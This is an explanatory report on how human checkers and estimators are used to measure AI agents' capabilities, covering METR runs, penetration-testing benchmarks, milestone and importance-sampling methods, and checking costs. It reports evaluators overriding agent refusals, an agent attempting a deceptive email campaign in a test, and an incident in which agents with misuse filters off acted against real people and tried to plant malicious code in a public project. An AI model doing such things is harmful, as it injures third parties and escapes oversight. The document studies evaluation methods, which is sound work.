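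The overseers also overrode refusals, because the study measured the agents' ability rather than their willingness. They might replace a sentence declining the task with one saying that the model would make a plan, and then let it continue. The replacements followed a formula and never contained information about the task. In one run, a test of whether an agent could carry out a deceptive email campaign against a volunteer, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. A score from that run describes the model without its refusals, which is relevant if someone might train them away but is of little use for judging the product that customers use.

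The overseers checked each action that could have affected the real world before allowing it. In the email task, they redirected any messages to themselves and replied as the task's instructions specified. This kept the test safe and still let them see what the agent would try next.

Only one intervention in the 48 runs fell outside these categories. The overseer ended a browsing session after the agent's browser reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. The agent tried other approaches but didn't complete the task.

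A run stopped when the agent succeeded, returned an answer, gave up, or got stuck repeating nearly identical commands with no significant change in its situation. Identifying such a loop required judgement, and more than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in one. The models ran at temperature zero, and the researchers note that small changes in temperature might affect looping.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, on four of the easier tasks. They failed most tasks even though a person overrode their refusals and repaired some of their tools by hand. Such help tends to raise scores, which makes the failures more convincing. The successes are harder to interpret without the logs. The researchers warned that better scaffolds or further training could produce more capable agents from the same models, and checking each step doesn't rule that out.

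### People as the hands of the model

In penetration testing, security specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In early studies of language models in this field, the models could suggest commands but had no way to run them, so a person typed them in and reported what happened.

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models this way on 13 practice machines, divided into 182 subtasks. They then built PentestGPT, a scaffold that uses separate model sessions to plan, write commands and condense the output. Certified testers had to carry out the models' instructions exactly, even when they saw an obvious error, and report the results without comment.

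*Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) criticised the PentestGPT study for not clearly defining how far the person was involved. This is only partly right, since the PentestGPT paper says that the person should only execute instructions, but there were exceptions. The testers used their expert knowledge to operate tools with graphical interfaces, then described each step to the model. They also adjusted the model's instructions when these suited an older version of a tool. Attempts continued until the model found a solution or reached a deadlock, which left room for judgement about when a model was stuck.

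PentestGPT also lets its user question and change the plan, which is useful in practice but makes it harder for a tester to only carry out the agent's instructions. Isozaki and colleagues describe a published demonstration in which a PentestGPT author worked out for himself that a firewall was blocking a tool, picked out the useful part of some output and prepared a script without asking the agent. This shows how naturally an expert starts solving the problem himself, but the demonstration wasn't a benchmark run, so it doesn't prove that the published scores include such help.

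Isozaki and colleagues tried to prevent this with 25 written rules. Their benchmark has 13 machines and 152 tasks. They derived the tasks from three public walkthroughs of each machine and confirmed them by running the steps themselves. Two researchers ran the tests, using PentestGPT with GPT-4o and with Llama 3.1 405B.

The rules specify how much of the work the tester may do in each situation. For most terminal commands and websites, the tester copies text to and from the model without interpreting it, and gives the model a website's full source code. If the model outputs an instruction to look up a known weakness, the tester pastes in the whole description. With graphical tools, the tester may act and interpret, but may not do anything that requires knowledge of penetration testing.

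The model gets five attempts at each step, or ten at the first round of information gathering, and tasks with several substeps get proportionally more. A password search that hasn't worked after about five minutes counts as a failure. If the model skips a step and later needs information it would have found there, the skipped step counts as failed with zero attempts. Refusals don't use up an attempt, because the researchers treat them as a problem with the prompt.

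When a task fails, the tester gives the model the correct command and its outcome, and the run continues. According to Isozaki and colleagues, the PentestGPT study stopped testing a machine at the first failed task. In their own tests, Llama passed 65 of the 152 tasks, or 43%. If that rate had held for every task, stopping at the first failure would have tested an average of fewer than two of the nearly twelve tasks per machine. Supplying the answers gave the researchers a result for every task, including late ones that an unaided agent would almost never have reached.

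These results measure how well each model performs a step when given the right information from earlier steps. They don't show that the model could have reached that step on its own. Neither model took full control of any machine without failing at least one task. The supplied answers may also help by showing the model which route the benchmark's creators took.

The written rules still left the tester some influence. One forbids hints, but another lets the tester choose a command that will succeed if the model lists many while gathering information. A tester who knows the solution can then turn a vague list into a correct action. The model might have found the right command within its five attempts anyway, so it is hard to say how much this rule raised the scores.

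The researchers acknowledge that this format may have favoured Llama. Llama passed 65 tasks and GPT-4o passed 52, but Llama tended to give general advice, and the testers had to ask what exactly they should do. The researchers had also added a sentence to Llama's prompts asking for comprehensive answers, and they ran each test only once. The ranking of the two models is therefore uncertain, much as it is when scaffold faults affect one model more than another.

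The testers also found that they handled some situations differently until they agreed on an explicit rule. The first version of the rules for a study like this is likely to be incomplete, so it helps to try them on a few runs that won't count towards the score.

### Step checking in 2025 and 2026

The method is now uncommon for measuring agents, though there is no good count of how often evaluators use it. In penetration testing, where it was once normal, software soon took over the person's job. *VulnBot* (2025) used the benchmark by Isozaki and colleagues only months after its release, and modified PentestGPT so that a program extracted its commands and ran them. *PentestEval* (2025) evaluates models separately on each stage of a penetration test, as the supplied answers had made possible, but uses software to do it. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes PentestGPT's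 dependence on people to run its tools as a bottleneck.

METR's practice changed too. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers examined a random sample of transcripts from failed runs, including 31 by a version of GPT-4.

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran the original version of PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and a newer autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8. With the original version, a person ran each proposed command and returned the full output, but did not choose actions or correct the model.

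Their stopping rule avoids a problem that the earlier studies left open, because it doesn't depend on the operator's opinion of the agent's strategy. The operator stopped any command still running after 30 minutes, and could stop it sooner only if its output showed sustained failure, such as repeated connection errors. The researchers also wrote a checklist of subtasks for two of the three machines before reading the transcripts, and gave credit only for direct evidence that the agent had completed a subtask. They excluded runs that ended because of infrastructure or scaffold faults.

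Kimi solved the easiest machine in all five attempts but stalled on the other two, after completing 7 to 9 of the 14 subtasks on each. Claude solved all three machines in every run that counted. Almost everything differed between the two setups, including the model, the scaffold and the person's role, so we can't isolate the person's effect by comparing them. Each condition also had only one to five runs. The operator never supplied an answer after Kimi stalled, so the study doesn't show which of the later subtasks Kimi could have done.

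Other recent work includes people for different purposes. *HAS-Bench* (2026) evaluates people and agents working together. Its audit covered 13 tasks where more human input had turned success into failure, and a language model attributed seven of the failures to premature interventions and six to redundant or distracting ones. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) replaces the overseer with a program that follows fixed rules, and uses human annotators to check its verdicts. The program applies its rules consistently, but it can repair only the kinds of fault those rules cover.

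### Approval features and safety

Current software makes it easy to have a person check an agent's tool calls before they run. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can require human approval for every tool call or only for selected ones, such as shell commands. According to AISI's *Tool Approval*, the operator can approve a call, reject it or end the run.

But the operator can't edit a call, so an evaluator who wants to repair a garbled one has to write a custom approver, which can change the arguments but not switch to a different tool. The log keeps both the original call and the replacement.

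An evaluator who uses approval to look for scaffold faults could miss some of them. For its own tools, Inspect checks a call's arguments before asking for approval, so a call with invalid arguments fails before the operator sees it. If the scaffold mangled the request, the only sign may be an error in the transcript. Approval also happens before the tool runs, so the operator has to check separately whether the result came back intact.

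Rejecting a call tells the model that someone rejected it, which may be a useful hint. If an agent runs its own tool loop outside Inspect, rejecting one call discards every call in the same response, and three rejected responses in a row end the run. An operator who rejects calls freely can therefore cause a failure that looks like the agent's.

Many developers have a person approve an agent's actions for safety rather than measurement. In *Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (2025), operators review each command because models make things up and some commands could damage a system. *AutoPentest* (2025) needs a person only to watch the commands and deny unsafe ones. Neither arrangement is meant to distinguish model failures from scaffold failures.

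Safety is a good reason to supervise a run, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AISI was testing agents on simulated networks, with internet access on and the model providers' misuse filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the investigation found no resulting harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nothing had been set up to watch the evaluation as it ran, so general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic afterwards. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

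If an operator blocks a dangerous step, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it would have worked, and counting the run as a failure would understate the model's ability. The operator can instead simulate the step's result, as METR's overseers did, and let the run continue, but only if the simulated result is believable and gives the agent no extra help. When that isn't possible, the evaluator should stop the run and report it separately from the agent's failures.

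## Estimating unaided success from helped attempts

Even when the person follows strict rules, a step-checked run measures the model and the person together. Judging whether a model is dangerous, or whether a product can work unsupervised, requires knowing how often the agent would succeed alone. Researchers have tried to calculate that rate from helped attempts, which is possible only for some kinds of help.

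### How a checker's skill gets into the result

Choosing among a model's outputs is the hardest form of help to detect afterwards. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model writes a usable output half the time at each one. Alone, it finishes about one run in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). Now suppose it writes four outputs at every step and a person passes on a usable one whenever there is one. A step fails only if all four are bad, so the success rate rises to (1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰, or 52%. The model wrote every word of the transcript, so someone who reads only the chosen outputs won't notice the help.

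Telling the model that an action was wrong also gives it information. A model that has narrowed a fault down to four files and picks one at random is right 25% of the time. If a person says only "wrong" after each bad pick, the model can rule out that file, and its chance of finding the fault within three picks is 75%. A failing test would often have given it the same signal. The person's skill contributes to the result when they give the signal earlier than the environment would have, or when the environment would never have given it.

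A person's unrequested help raises a model's success rate most when it covers the hardest step. A model that passes each of nine steps 95% of the time, and a tenth step 10% of the time, finishes 6% of its runs alone. If a person does the tenth step, the model finishes 63%.

In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) measured how much a human helper can improve an agent's penetration testing. In each of the benchmark's 33 tasks, the agent has to break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden string. Twenty-two tasks are textbook exercises, and 11 use publicly disclosed flaws in real software. One version of the agent, running on GPT-4o, worked alone. In the other version, a person gave the agent one subtask at a time. The agent worked on each subtask without help and wrote a report, which the person read before setting the next one.

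| Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises (22) | 27% | 59% |
| Real-world flaws (11) | 9% | 73% |
| All (33) | 21% | 64% |

The published sample subtasks give the agent information as well as a plan. One tells the agent to keep looking for a weak configuration, which implies that there is one and that the agent has missed it. Another tells the agent that it made a mistake in exploiting a particular program and should correct it, which confirms that the program was the right target.

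On the real-world tasks, the unaided agent often relied on a network scanner's summary and didn't look closely enough to identify the vulnerable application. It got through this stage on 55% of the tasks, while the assisted agent did so on all of them. The help made less difference in cryptography, where the number of solved tasks rose from none to one out of four.

The person's knowledge probably doesn't account for the whole 43-percentage-point gain. The assisted agent's scaffold also cleared its working memory after each subtask and kept only the report, which Gioacchini and colleagues list among the approach's advantages. An evaluator could separate the two effects by clearing the unaided agent's memory in a similar way. Writing all the subtasks before the run would also keep the person from reacting to the agent's mistakes.

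### How a checker can do harm

Help can also turn a success into a failure. *HAS-Bench* ran GPT-4.1 on 115 coding tasks and 30 research tasks with different amounts of human involvement, using a second copy of GPT-4.1 to play the human. In the middle setting, the simulated human and the agent worked as equal partners. In the most active setting, the simulated human also volunteered prepared information at a fixed turn, which raised the success rate from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research.

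The averages combine gains and losses. The extra input rescued 27 tasks but broke the 13 in the audit described earlier. The balance was worse in research, where it rescued 8 tasks and broke 7. Six of the seven premature interventions were in research, while five of the six redundant or distracting ones were in coding. The auditing model classified none of the input as misleading, so even accurate information can apparently do harm if it comes too early or repeats what the agent already has.

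The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each task ran once per setting, so some of the 13 might have failed on a rerun with no extra input. The auditing model could have attributed a failure to an unrelated error by the agent but never did, which seems optimistic.

The same kind of help also affects models differently. Moving from full automation to equal partnership raised GPT-4.1's average success rate by 16.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.2. Changing only the simulated human helper's personality in *HAS-Bench* changed success rates by up to 21.8 points in coding and 33.4 in research. An evaluator therefore can't estimate unaided success by subtracting a standard amount from a helped score.

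### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examines two methods that try to estimate an agent's unaided success rate. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed them for tasks that agents rarely complete. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 runs needs, on average, 1,000 full runs to produce one success. If it fails 100 times in a row, the evaluator learns only that its success rate is probably below 3%.

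The milestone method divides the task into stages that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts each stage as if the agent had already completed the earlier ones, using either a human-written solution or one of the agent's own successful attempts. The estimate is the product of the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of completing the second milestone given that the first is complete.

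Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so its true success rate is 1%. An estimate from 100 full runs has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself, and the runs have a 37% chance of including no successes. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the standard error falls to 0.43 points. If each milestone is half the task, these attempts take about as much total work as the 100 full runs.

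More generally, with N attempts at each stage and stage success rates pᵢ, the variance of the product is approximately p² Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(N pᵢ), where p is the success rate for the whole task. Estimating p from N full runs gives a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Højmark and colleagues prove that the first variance is never larger than the second.

A precise estimate can still be wrong, so they tested the method on ten short tasks that agents completed often enough for the success rate to be measured directly. The tasks involved running code, using a terminal, and solving logic and mathematics problems, with two to eight milestones each. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from the agent's own earlier successes.

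The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. The strict grading required every intermediate answer, in the right order, as well as the final one. The other required only the final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Its upper limit (97.5%) | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
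| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The measured rate fell outside the estimate's interval on just one task under strict grading, but on seven when only the final answer counted. Each measured rate comes from 100 runs and has some error too, so a narrow miss like the one on the Collatz task could be chance. But the estimate was below the final-answer rate on all ten tasks, and by more than 35 points on the scavenger hunt and the freon task.

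The estimates came out low because milestones describe one way of doing a task, and agents often find others. Suppose an agent has to fix two unrelated bugs and succeeds at each 90% of the time, for a true success rate of 81%. If the milestones put bug A first, but the agent starts with bug B in half of its runs, the estimate drops to about 40%. In the login repair, a milestone that requires reproducing the fault would exclude an agent that fixes the code right after reading it. The strict grading also fails an agent that does all the work but forgets to submit an intermediate answer.

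Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should suit the method. They expect larger errors on complex work, such as debugging a big codebase, that can be solved in more ways.

Starting each stage from a clean state can also make the estimate too high. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which programming agents do much worse when they build on their own earlier work. In ChainSWE, where agents fix a series of bugs in the same project, they fixed 58.9% of bugs when each fix started from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited their own previous changes. A milestone estimate that starts from human-written solutions is therefore not a safe lower bound, because it leaves out the effects of the agent's own poor work as well as some routes to success.

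Peng and colleagues suggest checking the product against real full runs with a measure they call the horizon residual, Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed). If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the product predicts a success rate of 41%. If it succeeds in only 10% of full runs, Γ is about 1.41, meaning the observed rate is about a quarter of the predicted one. Γ doesn't explain the gap, and it can't be calculated without some full successes. An evaluator who has none would have to measure it on easier tasks of the same kind and hope that the result carries over.

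They also warn against multiplying averages across tasks. If an agent always passes both stages of one task but passes each stage of another 20% of the time, its average success rate is 52%. Multiplying the average stage rates, 60% each, gives 36%.

The product is most believable when all the steps are alike. For example, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates a model's success per step from a random subset of steps in a disk-moving puzzle. The error rate changed very little as the number of disks grew. Few tasks that evaluators care about have such uniform steps.

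### Charging for an expert's choices

The second method, expert best-of-N, brings in an expert when an agent can't get past a milestone. At each step, the model writes N possible outputs, and software sorts them by the probability the model gave them. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the run continues from that output.

The method charges for this help in bits, a measure of information. Picking output number i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The formula comes from treating 1/(i(i + 1)) as the probability, before anyone looks, that the expert will pick number i. These probabilities add up to 1 over all i, and in information theory an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. To turn the total cost back into a success rate, the evaluator computes 2 to the power of minus the number of bits, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities:

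P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

The first output takes 1 bit of help, which multiplies the estimate by 1/2. The second takes 2.6 bits, which multiplies it by 1/6, and the third takes 3.6 bits, which multiplies it by 1/12.

This method can underestimate unaided success because it counts one bit of help, halving the estimate, even when the expert accepts the model's first output. If the expert does this at every step of a ten-step task, the estimate is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. But if 99% of the model's outputs at each step are good, the agent would complete about 90% of its runs alone, so the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 900.

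Adding trivial steps makes the error worse. If the agent also has to print "hello world" at the end, its real success rate barely changes, but the estimate halves. With enough such steps, an easy task needs as many bits as a hard one. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can convert bits into a success rate, because tasks with the same number of bits can have very different rates.

The error is larger for easier steps. If the outputs came in random order, a step where 10% of them are good would multiply the estimate by 0.08 on average, which is close to the correct 0.10. A step where half are good would multiply it by 0.31 instead of 0.50, and one where 99% are good by 0.50 instead of 0.99. Long tasks usually contain many easy steps, and more steps are easy for a better model, so the method should become less accurate as models improve.

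Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the same ten tasks, with 16 outputs per step and three runs per task. It underestimated the final-answer rate on every task. The clearest case is "double then double", in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the method estimated 0.4%, about what eight accepted first outputs would give (1/256). The method also estimated 0.4% for the scavenger hunt, where the measured rate was 79%. It gave a higher estimate, 0.8%, to the agent script task, which was the hardest, with a measured rate of 3%, than to "double then double", which was the easiest.

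Three runs per task is a small sample, but the errors are too large and consistent for that to explain them. The researchers also left failed runs out of the average, which would have raised the estimates.

### The weight that would be correct

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate how often something rare happens by using a process that makes it happen more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the unaided agent produces a transcript x, and q(x) the probability that the agent and the expert produce it together. The evaluator collects transcripts from the helped process and multiplies each result X, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, by the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The average is then the unaided success rate, because the q cancels:

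Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × X(x) = Σ p(x) × X(x)

This only works if the helped process can produce every transcript in which the unaided agent would succeed.

Suppose a share g of the model's possible outputs at one step is acceptable, and the expert reads them in random order and takes the first acceptable one. If the model writes an acceptable output with probability p, the expert chooses it with probability p/g. The correct weight is p divided by p/g, which is g. If 99% of outputs are acceptable, the correct weight is 0.99, while expert best-of-N uses at most 1/2. Over ten such steps, the correct weights multiply to about 0.90.

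The evaluator doesn't know g, but can estimate it without bias. The expert marks every acceptable output among the N, software picks one of the marked outputs at random, and the evaluator multiplies the weight by the share of the N outputs that were marked. If 12 of 16 outputs are acceptable, the weight is multiplied by 0.75 at that step. A run that reaches a step with no acceptable outputs counts as zero and has to stay in the average.

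The expert's judgement can still bias the estimate. If the expert rejects outputs the agent would have recovered from, the estimate leaves out those successes, much as milestones leave out valid routes. If the expert picks the best output instead of a random acceptable one, the estimate tends to be too high, because each later step starts from a better position than the agent would usually reach.

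No weight can correct for a hint, because an unaided agent never receives a message from a person pointing out its mistake. p(x) is therefore zero for any transcript that contains one, and the run adds nothing to the estimate. The subtasks in *AutoPenBench* have the same effect, so nobody can work out an unaided rate from its 64%. Repairing a scaffold fault is different if the evaluator wants to know the success rate with a working scaffold, because the transcript from a working scaffold would have contained the repaired result anyway.

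### Later estimators of rare success

Importance sampling becomes harder as transcripts get longer. Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, and a transcript's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all its tokens. If p is 1% higher than q for every token, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and a few such runs can dominate the average.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this. They adjust a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, limit how far it moves from the original, and weight its outputs by p/q. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2,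 a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Knowing that a failure happens between once in a million and once in 100 million runs may be enough for some safety decisions, but not for comparing two similar models.

Another approach keeps the original model and changes which attempts continue. Højmark and colleagues suggested one such method, weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The procedure starts many responses with equal weights that add up to 1. At set points, it pauses them and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, drawing them at random in proportion to their weights. It then divides each group's total weight equally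 among its remaining responses. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting.

Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but bad groups can make it much less precise. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The better groupings were about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but grouping by toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. Even with a good grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the rate.

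Evaluators with many tasks can also use results on some tasks to inform estimates for others. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a curve to the spread of success rates across problems and uses it to predict how many the model would solve with many more attempts. This method gives a prediction even when many problems have no observed successes, but the prediction depends on the curve's assumed shape where data is scarcest.

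Weighted ensemble sampling looks the most promising for step-checked runs because it can use a person's judgement without biasing the score. A person could sort paused runs by how promising they look, while software chose at random which ones to copy. Good judgement would make the estimate more precise and poor judgement would make it noisier, but neither would shift it on average. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on single responses, where copying an unfinished attempt means copying text. Copying an agent's attempt also requires copying the state of its environment, which an evaluator can do for a container but not for a live website or a person waiting for a reply.

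## What human checking costs and what can replace part of it

Weighted sampling can make better use of a checker's judgement, but someone still has to read every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per task and a checker spends two minutes on each step. Checking one run then takes 100 minutes. Testing the agent five times on each of 150 tasks means 750 runs and 1,250 hours of checking, or about 31 weeks of full-time work. That covers only one model in one scaffold, and comparing five models would take one person about three years.

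In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) valued the time of the AI researchers they recruited at $119 an hour. At that rate, checking one model costs nearly $150,000, assuming two minutes per step. The actual time varies, since approving a command that lists files takes seconds, while working out whether a scaffold has garbled 2,000 lines of test output can take much longer.

The easiest way to reduce human checking is to check fewer runs of each task. If the tasks represent a larger class of similar work, the variance of the average score is B/T + W/(TR), where T is the number of tasks, R is the number of runs per task, B is the variance of success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. For example, if the agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09.

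| Checked runs | Hours | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tasks, five runs each | 1,250 | 3.4 |
| 150 tasks, one run each | 250 | 4.1 |
| 30 tasks, five runs each | 250 | 7.7 |

Checking one run per task instead of five saves 1,000 hours and adds less than a point to the standard error. Keeping the repeats and cutting the number of tasks to 30 saves as much time but more than doubles the error. Repeats show how reliably an agent performs each task, but automated runs can supply that information.

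With fewer hours of checking, the result soon becomes too imprecise to use. A person can check 20 runs in 33 hours. If half of them succeed, the 95% interval is about 28% to 72%. In the earlier example, detecting one model's 17-point lead over the other took about 110 runs of each model, which would take about 370 hours to check.

### Finding experts and getting them to agree

A checker who couldn't do the task may overlook a fault in a tool's output, so checking requires specialists. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts' attempts cost an average of $9,123 per run, compared with $282 for the best model. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than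 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. Checking an agent's attempt usually takes less time than doing the task, but both require the same few specialists.

Two experts may also treat the same run differently. If they agree 98% of the time on whether to intervene at a step, and their disagreements are independent, they will handle all 50 steps alike in only 36% of runs. People agree much less often on harder judgements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept only the labels in which they reported strong confidence. Even so, *TASTE* estimates that people agree on 77% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. Deciding whether a scaffold cut off a file is less subjective than choosing a research proposal, so step checkers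 should agree more often than that, but probably not on every step.

Another reason step-checked results are hard to reproduce is that a different team can't recreate the original checker's knowledge and habits, whereas it can rerun an automated evaluation from the same code. Checkers' judgment can also change as they work, because after watching one run of a task they know where the difficulty lies and may read the next run with that in mind. Rotating checkers across tasks and models keeps the effect of one strict or generous person from falling on a single model's score.

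To measure the differences that remain, the evaluator can ask a second person to review some of the recorded runs, without seeing the first person's log, and mark where they would have intervened. The second person has to judge each step as recorded, because a different intervention would have changed the steps that followed. Reviewing a tenth of the 750 runs this way adds 125 hours.

### Agents that work for many hours

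Longer tasks make all of this more expensive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

These figures measure how long a skilled person needs for the task, and the agent may finish much sooner. But if the time needed to check each step of a run grows in proportion to these figures, it rises about tenfold a year for agents working at the limit of their ability. At two minutes per step, a run of 1,000 steps takes 33 hours to check, and 750 such runs take 25,000 hours.

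No one can check steps for 33 hours without a break. Either the agent waits overnight, or a second checker takes over and has to catch up on the run so far. While the agent waits, a login session may expire or a background job may finish, so the checking can change the test conditions.

Evaluators also have fewer long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Adding long tasks had already narrowed METR's intervals, but by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models could do nearly all of the expanded suite and METR needed longer tasks again.

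Software can't always replace human judges. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when evaluators score the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Some tasks in the November 2026 study have no obvious automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason for caution about using models to grade this kind of work.

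### Testing each stage from a correct start

Experts can save time by writing down the correct intermediate results once, so that software can start every model from them. Multiplying the stage results to get a success rate for the whole task has the same problems as the milestone method, but the separate results can still show where an agent is weak.

*PentestEval* applies this idea to penetration testing. Five experts built 12 vulnerable web systems and wrote reference answers for the 346-task benchmark. The benchmark divides an attack into six stages: collecting information about the target, listing possible weaknesses, discarding those that can't apply, choosing which to attack next, writing the exploit, and revising it if it fails. In the third stage, for example, a model receives a list of weaknesses and a profile of the target, and should discard a Windows flaw if the target runs Linux.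 Using the reference answers, the team ran more than 3,000 stage tests on nine models. The models were especially weak at choosing the next attack and writing the exploit, with average scores of around 0.25.

Fixed tools collect the information in the benchmark's first stage, so the results don't show whether a model could have gathered it. In a real attack, the agent may also learn something that means it should return to an earlier stage, and none of the six stages tests whether it would decide to do so.

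In *PentestEval*, PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of full runs when a person carried out its commands and in 31% when a program did. If the study's 180 full runs were divided equally among its five setups, each had 36, and the difference is three runs, which could easily be chance.

*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses stage tests for agents that research academic questions. For each of 200 questions based on published papers, doctoral students prepared a plan, a list of correct sources, and 15 to 20 statements labelled true or false. In the end-to-end mode, an agent searches with its own plan and writes its report from whatever it finds. In the isolated mode, it searches with the students' plan and writes from the students' plan and sources. If a model finds few sources with its own plan but many with the students' plan, its planning was the problem.

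The published experiments don't quite make that comparison, because Guo and colleagues tested complete research agents in the first mode and bare language models in the second. The reference answers also restrict what counts as correct. For a question based on a research paper, only that paper earns credit, even if another source would answer the question just as well. Guo and colleagues accept this restriction because it makes failures easier to diagnose and results easier to reproduce.

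Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, give an agent the correct context only after it fails. Their benchmark has 70 web systems with publicly known flaws. An agent must first name the flaw by its standard identifier. If it can't, the software adds the right identifier to the prompt before the agent goes on to the attack.

Yu and colleagues contrast a success rate of up to 90% with accurate context against a recall of about 50%, where recall is the share of flaws that agents identified unaided. This makes identifying flaws look like the main weakness, but the two figures come from different conditions. The 90% belongs to Hexstrike-AI when it also had a library of tested exploit templates, and with that library it identified 90% of the flaws too. The results for five agents on 50 flaws, all using Gemini 3 Pro, allow a fairer comparison:

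| Agent | Identified, no library | Exploited, no library | Identified, with library | Exploited, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without the library, only Hexstrike-AI exploited many more flaws than it identified. With the library, the other four agents were worse at exploiting flaws than at identifying them. The results therefore don't support the view that identifying flaws is the general bottleneck.

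They do reveal successes that an end-to-end score would miss. In 51 cases without the library, an agent failed to identify a flaw but exploited it once given the identifier. If all 51 come from the 250 attempts in the table, agents exploited 91 of the 134 flaws they had identified (68%) and 51 of the 116 they had missed (44%). An end-to-end test would have recorded only the 91, a success rate of 36%. Multiplying the average rates for the two stages gives about 30%, which is too low because the flaws agents missed also seem to have been harder to exploit.

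A model given a flaw's identifier may have memorized a published exploit for that exact flaw. Yu and colleagues suggest that future tests supply only the vulnerable address, the parameter and the type of weakness. Like milestones, starting from a correct state leaves out any damage from the agent's own earlier mistakes.

### Letting a fixed agent carry out the decisions

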